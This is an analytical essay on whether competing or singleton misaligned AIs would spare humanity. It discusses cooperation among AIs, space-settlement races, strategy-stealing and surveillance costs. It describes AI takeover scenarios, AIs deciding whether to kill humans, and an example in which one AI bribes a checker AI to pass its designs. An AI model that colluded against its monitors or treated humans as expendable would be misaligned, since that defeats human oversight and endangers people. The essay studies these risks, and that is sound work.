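In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that competition often produces cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who don't. He thinks human kindness, honesty and anger at cheats evolved for this reason, and that societies of AIs might develop something similar. He lists six conditions that made cooperation possible among humans, and the table compares how well they might hold among AIs and between AIs and people.

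| Millidge's condition | Among AIs | Between AIs and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Holds in a multipolar world | Fails after a takeover |
| Both sides gain from dealing with each other | Holds unless their goals are directly opposed | Holds only while humans have something to offer |
| Ways to prevent cheating and deception | Might become almost perfect | Humans could neither detect nor punish most cheating |
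| Memory and reputation | Probably stronger than among humans | AIs might not judge each other by how they treat humans |
| Good communication | Could exchange thoughts directly | Limited to human language and speed |
| Too little computing power to work out every case | May fail | May fail |

The last condition matters because people follow rules such as "don't steal" partly to avoid calculating whether each theft would benefit them. An AI that could always do the calculation might cooperate only while it benefited from cooperating. Millidge also thinks that AIs might merge instead of trading, or that a single-minded AI might have little to trade with another.

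Humans fail the first condition most clearly. Millidge points out that a coalition of AIs could restrain one that is stronger than any other single AI, as long as it isn't stronger than all of them together. But people would add almost nothing to such a coalition. He suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part, and making as many AIs as possible share human values so that they would unite against those that don't, but he says he has no good answers.

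A commenter on the talk compared a society of cooperating AIs to a world containing only companies. Companies have reputations and keep contracts, but nobody would value such a world for the companies' sake. Another commenter thought AIs that cooperated only because it was useful would betray their partners as soon as circumstances changed, unlike AIs that valued friendship for itself.

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humans. He argues that humans cannot reliably analyse a superintelligence's code, so they cannot tell whether it will keep a promise. In his example, one AI designs tiny machines and people assign another to check the designs. The designer could promise the checker half the universe for letting its designs through, and a checker able to verify the promise would accept.

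If Yudkowsky is right, though, competition would no longer explain why people died. AIs that can divide the universe so reliably could also share the loss from sparing humans. Even if only one of twenty equal AIs cared, it would give up only 20 billionths of its holdings. People would die because no AI cared enough to give up even that much, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

An agreement among AIs could also protect humans without including them as parties. Yudkowsky and Soares note that animals have only the legal protections that suit human values and tastes, such as limited laws for pets and ecosystems. People made those laws without bargaining with animals, and the laws bind even people who don't care about animals. An AI that cared about humans could seek a similar rule from other AIs and offer them something in return for accepting it.

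The weakness of such protection is that the protectors choose its terms. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) notes that cats have been surprisingly successful at getting humans to serve their interests, but humans also cooperate to spay them, and cats cannot influence that decision. Humans protected by AIs could be in the same position. Among the ten equal AIs, one that would give up at most a billionth of its holdings would not give up the ten billionths needed to preserve the Earth. If storing scanned minds took a trillionth of all resources, as Redwood Research suggested, that AI would have to give up only ten trillionths of its holdings. That is well within its limit, so it could store the scans whether or not people regarded them as survival.

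## Competing first and paying later

An AI that could not reach any agreement with its rivals might still save people by competing as hard as the others until the contest was over, and only then devoting resources to humans. Writers on the future have developed this idea mainly for space settlement, where speed might decide who owns nearly everything.

### Colonists selected for speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading outwards from star to star. A probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up industry there and launches more seeds. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in empty star systems, so the first seed to land at an oasis owns it. He also assumes that colonists want different things, that each colony acts independently, and that the process lasts for a very long time.

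The number of seeds that a colony can expect to deliver to the next oasis is

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has for launching seeds, C is the resources needed to launch one seed, and A is the number of seeds that must set out for one to arrive. A colony can raise G by staying longer and gathering more, or it can leave sooner and fly faster, which lowers G. If colonists at the front had a G above one, some of their descendants could trade the surplus for speed and pull ahead. The front therefore moves at the highest speed that keeps G at one, and on average one seed from each oasis survives to settle another.

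Colonists at the front need all their resources to stay there. If they held back a tenth at every stop, G would fall to 0.9, and after 44 stops they would have about 1% as many colonies as they started with. They could restore G only by staying longer, which would make them fall behind the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Even colonists who fell behind would use what they had to chase the front, as long as they kept their ancestors' preferences.

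Hanson's model leaves out coordination between colonies and barely covers slower waves of colonists with different preferences. It also assumes an unchanging universe, so the race never has to end.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term consequences of advanced AI, answered this argument in 2012. He imagined two civilisations that start near each other, at about the same time, in an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. He argued that the Eudaimonians would settle space almost exactly as fast as the Locusts.

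His main point is that the Eudaimonians can wait until after the race to make anyone happy. They can burn resources for speed, as the Locusts do, until their probes reach the most distant galaxies within range. Burning one star system to reach several others increases the number of happy lives they can eventually support. As empty galaxies run out, they gain less and less by burning resources, and they would have no reason to burn the last galaxies they reached.

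The probes would need instructions for what to do afterwards. Each probe must already carry an AI, star maps and extensive technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Shulman suggests that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to this data, or could simply tell the probe to obey orders sent later. Data storage would make up only a small part of a probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind the Locusts, or three to four days' travel at close to the speed of light. Collisions, exploding stars and uneven distances between stars would make far more difference. Shulman also expects error correction to keep the instructions intact.

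The expansion of space puts everything beyond some billions of light years out of reach, so the race between probes ends long before a handicap of a trillionth can build up. In an endless universe without that limit, even a handicap that small would be too much, because after a trillion trillion light years the faster probes would have surrounded the slower ones and taken almost everything.

The effects of larger handicaps might still have time to build up, depending on how often the colonists stop. *Space races*, a study of how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's short hops allow many generations of selection, while long-range settlement allows few. *Eternity in six hours* describes long-range settlement, in which one solar system launches probes directly to other galaxies. The table gives the size of a handicapped group relative to an equal rival after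 a journey of 10 billion light years.

| Route | Generations | Handicap of 0.1% per generation | Handicap of one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One launch to each galaxy, then one to each star | 2 | 99.8% | 99.9999998% |
| Hops of 10 million light years | 1,000 | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Hops of 10 light years | 1 billion | practically nil | 37% |

The last row is an extreme case, because probes would find few stars to stop at between galaxies. It shows that the number of doublings is not always the right measure of how long selection has to work. An economy has room for only about 114 more doublings, but colonists at Hanson's front barely multiply from one stop to the next and could make far more than 114 stops.

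An AI that only wanted to spare the people now alive would have no handicap at later stops, because it would have nobody to support there. It would lose only the time it spent on humans before leaving. If that took a month, the delay would be about eight times as long as the lag Shulman calculated. His two civilisations also start from different places, so each has a region it will reach first, which is not true of two AIs that start on the same planet.

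Luck could still make the month unimportant. Suppose two AIs send equally fast probes to every galaxy, the first to arrive keeps it, and chance shifts each arrival time by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If one AI leaves later by a time L that is much shorter than σ, it loses about

0.56 × L/σ

of the share it could have expected. If σ were 1,000 years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 21,000. For the loss to be as small as a billionth, σ would have to be about 47 million years, or 0.5% of a journey lasting 10 billion years. Variation that large is conceivable, but probes that all travelled at very nearly the speed of light might differ by much less.

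Hanson commented that Shulman's argument works for colonists who control a large part of the original frontier and are patient enough to compete first, but that this requires "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

Hanson (2008) had already accepted much of this in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*. Colonists who, far behind the front, occasionally divert a tiny fraction of their resources can stay competitive for a long time because selection works against them only weakly. Those who stay behind then determine what the settled region becomes. Hanson also argued that once enough colonists with different aims had left, nobody behind them could reward or punish them effectively, so AIs that wanted an agreement about settling space would have to enforce it before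 the probes left.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Shulman's argument is an example of the strategy-stealing assumption, because the Eudaimonians keep their share by copying the Locusts. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) takes its name from the mathematics of games. In some games, if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could use it instead, so the second player cannot have one.

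Carlsmith lists several ways the assumption could fail. The Eudaimonians could copy a locust only up to a point, because they would stop burning galaxies once doing so destroyed more than it helped them reach. Some agents refuse to lie or steal, or avoid methods that cause suffering. Some spend time reflecting, or checking that their successors share their values, while their rivals press ahead. People might also be easier to persuade of some values than of others. Finally, an agent may have something fragile to protect, such as "frail biological humans".

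A misaligned AI with a faint wish to spare people might have few of these weaknesses. It could lie, steal, burn galaxies and ignore suffering as readily as its rivals, provided the people survived. But it would still have to protect fragile humans, which would put it at a disadvantage against any rival that didn't.

Christiano suggested applying the assumption only to an agent's preferences about the long term. An agent that also cares about the near future spends some resources now and has a smaller share later. He thought this would be a one-time loss that didn't change the basic argument, but a critic replied that a one-time loss could still be large.

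A wish to spare the people now alive is largely a preference about the near future. The happy people whom the Eudaimonians want to create don't exist yet, so the race can't kill them, but living people need air, food and tolerable temperatures throughout it. An AI that copied a locust in every respect would boil the oceans when the locust did, and the people it wanted to spare would be dead by the time it won. Shulman's reply therefore works for the future people he had in mind, but it protects living people only if the AI can keep them alive with few resources until the contest ends, or store them in a form that it can revive.

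### What could wait

The table compares what an AI would have to do during the contest with what it could leave until afterwards. The delays for preserving the Earth and for shelters are Greenblatt's estimates.

| Way of sparing people | During the contest | Afterwards | Would it spare the people now alive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveable Earth | Limit industry on the surface, with a delay of less than three years and probably less than one | Leave the Earth its sunlight | Yes |
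| Shelters for everyone | Move people in, probably in under a month, then feed and defend them | Restore the Earth | Yes |
| Shelters for a few | The same work on a smaller scale | Restore the Earth and its population | Only those inside |
| Stored scans | Scan everyone and guard the data | Run the minds | Only if the AI runs them and they accept this as survival |
| Restoring the Earth alone | Keep seeds, genes and records | Rebuild the planet and create new people | No |

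Restoring the Earth is the easiest of these to postpone. An AI that had already settled other stars could replace the oceans and wildlife with a very small part of its wealth. But creating new people would not spare the original ones, so restoration counts as sparing humans only if shelters or scans have kept the original people alive.

Small shelters would reduce the delay, but an AI with a weak motive to spare humans would still shelter very few people. Suppose that sheltering all eight billion people takes a month, and that the time needed is proportional to the number of people. With annual doubling and one equal rival, an AI willing to give up a billionth of its expected share could shelter fewer than 300 people, and one willing to give up a thousandth could shelter about 280 million. The real numbers would probably be lower, since designing and building the first shelter takes time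 however few people it holds. A few hundred survivors might eventually repopulate the Earth, but nearly everyone now alive would have died.

Stored scans of people need no food during the contest, and the AI could wait to run them until it had computers to spare. But making the scans in time would be hard. If each scan took a day, scanning eight billion people in a month would require about 270 million machines working at once, and the factories that made those machines could have made weapons or more factories instead.

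Shulman's figure of a trillionth doesn't cover this data either. If one scan filled a petabyte (a million gigabytes), everyone's scans would fill eight million exabytes, probably far more than the rest of a probe's data. The AI would do better to leave the scans in a guarded store and have the probes carry only instructions to return to the scans or send resources back.

The AI might save more time by preserving people's brains, perhaps by freezing them, and scanning them after the contest. Nobody knows how to revive a person this way. Suppose preserving everyone takes a day, moving them into shelters takes a month, and people survive only if the AI protecting them wins. With annual doubling and an m of 20, an AI with one equal rival would have a 49% chance of winning after a day's delay and a 24% chance after a month's. Preservation would then roughly double people's chance of survival.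 This advantage would disappear if there were a 50% chance that the method failed or that the AI never revived anyone.

People stored as scans would remain dead unless the AI or its successors revived them. The AI would have to win the contest or keep enough territory to hold the scans, and its successors would still have to want to revive people they had never met.

### Keeping people fed during the race

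Keeping people alive might also take so few resources that an AI would not need to postpone anything. In an online debate about gradual disempowerment, the idea that humans could slowly lose control to AIs without a sudden takeover, one participant compared two AI companies. The people in company A only want AIs descended from theirs to have power, while the people in company B want to stay in control of as many resources as possible. Either company may be up to three months ahead, and every lead is equally likely.

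If B's AI does what its owners want, it can seek power exactly as A's does. It lets its owners decide how to use the resources in the long run, and uses a tiny fraction of them to keep people alive. The participant concluded that B would barely lose ground, and that if only one company could survive, B would have almost a 50% chance of being the survivor.

If B first had to spend a month making its AI trustworthy, it would win only if it led by more than a month, which happens in two cases out of six. The participant gave that month's work an even chance of success, so B's owners would win and stay in control in one case out of six. The participant thought the main disagreement with critics was whether such burdens are one-time or permanent.

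The participant put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world's output. A critic replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take nearly all of today's output, and that investors would prefer a company that employed only AIs to one that also paid a human. The participant answered that the argument was only about keeping people physically alive.

Very fast growth affects the food bill and the delay differently. If the economy doubles every period from today's size and the food bill stays at 1% of today's output, the company paying it ends up at most 2% smaller than its rival. The time needed to close that gap depends on how fast the company grows. A company that doubled once a year would need about 11 days. One that doubled every two weeks, a pace Hanson extrapolated from earlier jumps in economic growth, would need about ten hours.

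If either company can be up to L days ahead, and B loses d days by keeping people alive, B's chance of winning is

(L − d) / 2L

as long as d is no more than L. With leads of up to three months, losing 11 days lowers B's chance from 50% to 44%, while losing ten hours lowers it only to 49.8%. On this test, the claim that B barely loses ground holds better when growth is fast. It also holds better if the economy has grown a lot before the race becomes close, since the same food is then a smaller part of its output.

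But leads might also shrink when everything speeds up. If neither company could be more than three days ahead, losing ten hours would lower B's chance of winning to 43%, losing a day would lower it to 33%, and losing three days or more would make winning impossible. People also need more than food. If the race made the Earth's surface unliveable, B would have to build shelters too, and it would lose the race if it spent even a week on them.

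The participant's example therefore suggests only that a rich AI can feed people without falling far behind its competitors, but may not have time to make them safe. The same applies to a misaligned AI that wants to keep people alive, since its chance of winning depends on the time and resources it gives up, whatever its reasons.

### Whether the contest would end

An AI that plans to compete first and spend resources on humans later needs the competition to end. In space, whether it ends depends largely on how hard it is to take territory from an AI that already holds it.

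A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that space is defence-dominant, meaning that whoever reaches resources first can hold them easily. The commenter reasoned that an attacker has to send far more across the distances of space than the defender needs to hold its ground. Given those odds, the commenter estimated that letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are that space is defence-dominant.

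Hanson similarly assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need, so the first colonists at a star could hold it indefinitely. But his model doesn't show that this is true. He gave at least a 5% chance that his whole set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

The commenter gave reasons for doubt. The most efficient large structures in space might be unable to dodge an attack, so an AI that wanted to be safe would have to use less efficient ones. Someone might also find a way to start a destructive chain reaction. The extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which space falls into a lower-energy state and destroys everything in its path. The commenter thought it perhaps 40% likely that an advanced agent could cause this, and counted it separately from defence dominance because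 nobody would gain resources from it.

If defence takes a thousandth of the resources that attack does, an AI can use about a thousandth of what its territory is worth to protect it from an attacker that values it equally. Once the AI has claimed its share, it can stop racing and use the rest of its resources however it likes. Even an AI that came second would keep the star systems it had reached, along with any people or scans it had moved there.

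If attack and defence took equal resources, an AI might have to keep matching its rivals' weapons for as long as it had rivals. Spending a billionth of its resources on humans would still reduce its chance of winning an even war with an m of 20 by about ten billionths, ten times the reduction that an AI with such a weak wish to spare humans would accept. It would keep delaying that spending, and people alive at the time couldn't survive the delay.

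The 80% estimate also concerns space, while the AIs would begin on Earth, where their factories might be side by side and distance would protect nobody. An AI could hold its territory and still fail to keep the inhabitants alive. Hanson allows that long-range weapons might easily destroy a settlement even if capturing it would take too much effort. A rival that wanted the settlement's resources would gain little by destroying it, but one that wanted to make threats might gain more.

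An AI that expected a long war could try to move people away from Earth early. Lifting eight billion people out of Earth's gravity would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in 17 days, though an economy that had doubled ten times could supply that in about 25 minutes. The AI would also need ships and habitats for all of them, and building those could delay it far longer than the launch would. Moving scans of people instead would be much easier.

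## Whether a single ruling AI escapes the pressure

An AI that ruled alone would have no rivals to beat, so it would have no reason to put off sparing people. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) gives a well-known argument for a single ruler, but it is about how to protect the things people value, not how a misaligned AI would behave.

He first doubts that evolution keeps producing more worthwhile forms of life. He imagines a future of minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that handed more and more of their thinking to efficient, specialised modules might outcompete the rest, until the economy was still busy but contained no conscious beings. Or conscious minds might survive but work all the time, because those that gave up play, humour and art could afford more copies of themselves.

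Bostrom calls agents that keep up such pursuits "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. They could lose by dying out or by becoming an ever smaller share of a growing population. Humans who depended on an AI's protection would be in much more danger if it died out than if its share shrank, since even an AI much smaller than its rivals could feed eight billion people.

One remedy would be to prevent agents without these pursuits from appearing, but that would require control over all reproduction. Another would be to change which agents prosper, for example by taxing those that only multiply and subsidising those with these pursuits. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could steer evolution. If he is right, a singleton could keep a concern for humans from disappearing, but it doesn't follow that a misaligned singleton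 would have that concern to begin with.

### What a delay costs without rivals

For an AI with an equal rival, a setback reduces its share of everything the two own. For a singleton, the same setback only means reaching each stage of its growth later. If sparing humans leaves it at a fraction r of the size it would otherwise have been, and its industry doubles every T years, it is behind schedule by

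d = T × log₂(1/r)

and by Ord's figures it loses about d/(5 billion) of the reachable universe. The table assumes annual doubling.

| Setback | Loss to a singleton | Loss of expected share against one equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| One month's delay | 1 part in 60 billion | 3% |
| One year's delay | 1 part in 5 billion | 33% |
| Three years' delay | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 78% |
| Each of 44 doublings takes 1% longer | 1 part in 11 billion | 15% |

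An AI willing to give up a billionth of what it could own could wait five years if it ruled alone, but only a tenth of a second if it had an equal rival. An AI that ruled alone would still need some minimum of concern for humans, and it would need to be patient. If it would give up only a trillionth, it could wait less than two days, which is probably too short to move everyone into shelters. If it valued each year 1% less than the year before, it would count a month's delay as a loss of about one part in 1,200, far more than a billionth.

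By Greenblatt's estimates, removing competition would raise the chance that the AIs in power had a strong enough motive to spare people from about 70% to at most 85%. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would care about actual people at all, so on their view removing it would change very little.

### Humans as makers of a rival

Humans alone might be no match for a single ruling AI, but they could threaten its rule by building a second superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares treats this as a separate reason for an AI to remove them, which would apply even if it could gain nothing from their atoms or their sunlight. He thinks taking people apart would be much easier than monitoring everyone, because the AI would have to catch every attempt to build a rival while clever people tried to deceive it.

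The commenter who proposed several AI police for every person was replying to this argument. The commenter estimated that the police would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources, and thought they could also run the people's habitat.

The commenter's figure fits an AI with a vast energy supply better than a new one. Suppose each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard ran on 100 watts, about as much as a human body. The guards would use 8 trillion watts, which is one part in 48 trillion of the Sun's output but 40% of the energy humanity uses now. The AI would have to capture about 2% of the Sun's output for the guards to use less than a trillionth of its energy.

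A singleton could bear even the early expense. Suppose it started with an economy the size of today's, paid for the guards at the start of every year and doubled whatever was left. The first payment would take away 40% of the size it would otherwise have reached, the second 20%, the third 10% and so on, leaving it at a fifth of that size. It would then be about 2.3 years behind schedule and lose one part in 2 billion of the reachable universe. An AI that made the same payments while an equal rival made none would end up at a fifth of its rival's size, with a sixth of the total instead of half.

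*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long an institution run by AIs could last and estimates the cost of surveillance. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI watcher for every person would cost $700 trillion a year, about seven times the world's income. But computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, and advanced AI could speed up that decline.

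Finnveden and his co-authors write that a dominant institution that replaced the whole population with loyal AIs would be going "wildly beyond the requirements for stability." They think even constant surveillance of everyone would probably be unnecessary, because the institution would mainly need to control weapons and stop people from escaping its reach. A single ruling AI could guard against rival AIs mainly by watching chip factories and large power supplies, which are easier to monitor than eight billion people.

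None of this would persuade an AI that was completely indifferent to humans, which is the kind Soares was writing about. An AI with a faint wish to spare them would have to consider the chance that its guards fail. If it would lose everything in an uprising, a one-in-a-billion chance of one would outweigh any wish worth less than a billionth of what it has. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could get the chance of serious trouble well below one in a billion. The AI could reduce the risk further by keeping people in shelters without chip factories, or as stored scans, which can't build anything until the AI runs them.

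### Copies and distant branches

A reader of Soares's post pointed out that a superintelligence would be much better than humans at building the next superintelligence. Its own successors might therefore threaten it more than anything people could make.

Even exact copies of an AI can become rivals if its goals refer to itself, because each copy would want something different. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of copied human minds, which might come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness.

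Goals that refer to the outside world can change too. Error correction protects stored data, but an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and learning might alter its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could restart an unchanged original whenever it faced an important decision, reset its working copies often, and have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar scheme, in which decision-makers keep copies of an AI in several places and reload the original as a check.

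An institution could also let copies with different experiences vote. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of drifting, a majority of eleven copies would drift in about one vote in 2 billion. Voting would not help if one argument or discovery changed every copy in the same way. Finnveden and his co-authors say that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, and might halt philosophy or technical progress.

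A single ruling AI can run slow, careful checks because no rival would overtake it in the meantime. If the checks made each doubling take 1% longer, it would lose only one part in 11 billion of what it could have owned. But if it stopped technical progress before it could leave the Solar System, it would lose almost everything.

Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that an institution could store its values accurately and defend itself than that AIs' values would stay fixed. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he lists lock-in, the idea that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, among the weakest points in his earlier case for the importance of this century, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty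 hand-wavy."

*AGI and Lock-in* also assumes that people have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, and leaves open whether institutions would be stable after misaligned AIs took over. A misaligned single ruling AI would exist because its makers had failed to control its goals. It would then have to control its successors' goals, perhaps without knowing exactly how its own had arisen.

Distance makes supervision harder. A signal from the Earth reaches Neptune in about four hours but would take tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Finnveden and his co-authors think distant branches could remain faithful to the original AI if each set out with stable values. When branches met, they could settle any differences by a procedure fixed in advance. Hanson's model of space settlement, by contrast, assumes that colonies act independently and that selection favours the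 fastest.

Even if distant branches diverged, they would pose little danger to people on Earth. Supporting them would use none of a distant branch's resources, so the branch would gain nothing by ending that support. If it wanted the Solar System, it would have to come back and take it from the AI already there. A split near Earth in the first few years would be much more dangerous, because it would turn the singleton into several rivals sharing one planet.

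### Alien civilisations

Finnveden and colleagues think aliens are the most likely threat to a society that has otherwise fixed its values, because the aliens might already be more powerful when the two meet.

After Carlsmith's 2025 talk, an audience member asked whether a civilisation that limited its own competition would lose to aliens that hadn't. He agreed that it would lose, or have to join a wasteful arms race, if it met a fully grown civilisation devoted to power. But he doubts that there are any aliens to meet, and is surprised by how confident people are that such a meeting will happen. To him, the most natural explanation for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have seen no sign of aliens in such a large universe, is that life is extremely rare. Some people who expect to meet aliens rely on the "grabby aliens" model of rapidly expanding civilisations. Carlsmith finds its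 reasoning much more elaborate than his own, though he accepts that he could be wrong.

If there are aliens, they would still put far less pressure on a singleton than a rival on the same planet would. Suppose that alien civilisations at a distance of D light years in every direction begin to expand at the same time as the singleton. Everyone travels at close to the speed of light and keeps whatever they reach first. Ignoring the expansion of space, a singleton that set out d years late would lose a fraction of its territory equal to about

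3d/D

If D were a billion, an AI that delayed by a month would lose one part in 4 billion, about 15 times what it would lose without aliens. An AI willing to give up a billionth could still wait about four months.

War with the aliens would probably not make the delay much more important. Both sides would have stopped doubling long before they met, so a month lost on the Earth would no longer leave the singleton 6% smaller than its opponent. Civilisations that arose independently might also differ in age by millions of years, in which case a month would almost never determine which was stronger.

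### How the singleton came to power

If one AI gained a decisive advantage early, as Soares thinks is likely, it might never have to race another AI. If an AI won only after a long contest, humans would already have gone through the most dangerous period. By then, waste heat might have ruined the climate, or the fighting might have killed people directly.

The contest would also affect which AI ruled. Suppose two equal AIs fight, and the only one that cares about people loses a month by protecting them. With annual doubling and an m of 20, the caring AI wins 24% of the time. If the war also had a 50% chance of killing everyone, whichever AI won, there would be a 12% chance that people survived under a ruler that cared. A single AI with a 50% chance of caring, and no war to fight, would spare people half the time.

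Competition might also change the winner's motives. Carlsmith thinks it pushes agents to value power and resources for their own sake, since those that do may have an advantage. An AI that began with some concern for people might have lost it by the time it ruled, and would then have no reason to want it back. The prospect of permanent rule could also make the contest harsher, because a loser could not expect to keep a share of power.

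### One set of motives

If a single AI rules, human survival depends on that AI's goals. If five AIs each have an independent 30% chance of caring about humans, there is an 83% chance that at least one does, compared with 30% for a lone ruler. If the lone ruler doesn't care, no other AI can shelter people or pay it to spare them. People would also have little to offer it themselves. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI able to rearrange people's atoms into a better trading partner would do that instead of trading with them.

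A weak motive could also work against humans. In a comment under Soares's post, Christiano says that, with so little at stake, "tiny preferences one way or the other" would matter more than the resources an AI could gain by killing people. A slight dislike of humans could therefore be enough for a ruling AI to kill them, just as a slight liking could be enough for it to spare them. If the AI had rivals, it might hold back because one of them objected or because it had more urgent uses for its forces.

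A ruling AI might also care about something that only resembles humans. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about such a thing. He compares this to people who want to preserve nature but also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and so might alter nature deeply. An AI might likewise replace humanity with an improved imitation, which Soares does not count as sparing humans.

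The methods that could preserve a single ruling AI's concern for humans could also preserve its indifference to them. Carlsmith warns that people who favour central control over competition tend to imagine the version they would like best, when they might get a much worse one.

Aliens might still give an AI a reason to keep some record of people. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but it could still kill the people first. If Carlsmith is right that life is extremely rare, a singleton would have neither alien rivals nor alien customers.

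AIs that formed a binding union would count as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though they would still have several sets of motives. A member that cared about humans could compensate the others for letting humans survive, but any member with a veto could demand more than it would lose by agreeing.

| | Singleton (one AI) | Union of AIs by treaty | Open rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | The ruling AI, out of everything it owns | All members, or those that care if they compensate the rest | The AI that spares people, alone |
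| What losing ground means | Reaching distant galaxies slightly later | Almost nothing between members, because all of them wait together | A smaller share, or defeat in a war |
| Who could veto sparing | Only the ruling AI, and nobody could overrule it | Any member whose consent the treaty requires | Any AI able to ruin the Earth or overpower the people's protector |
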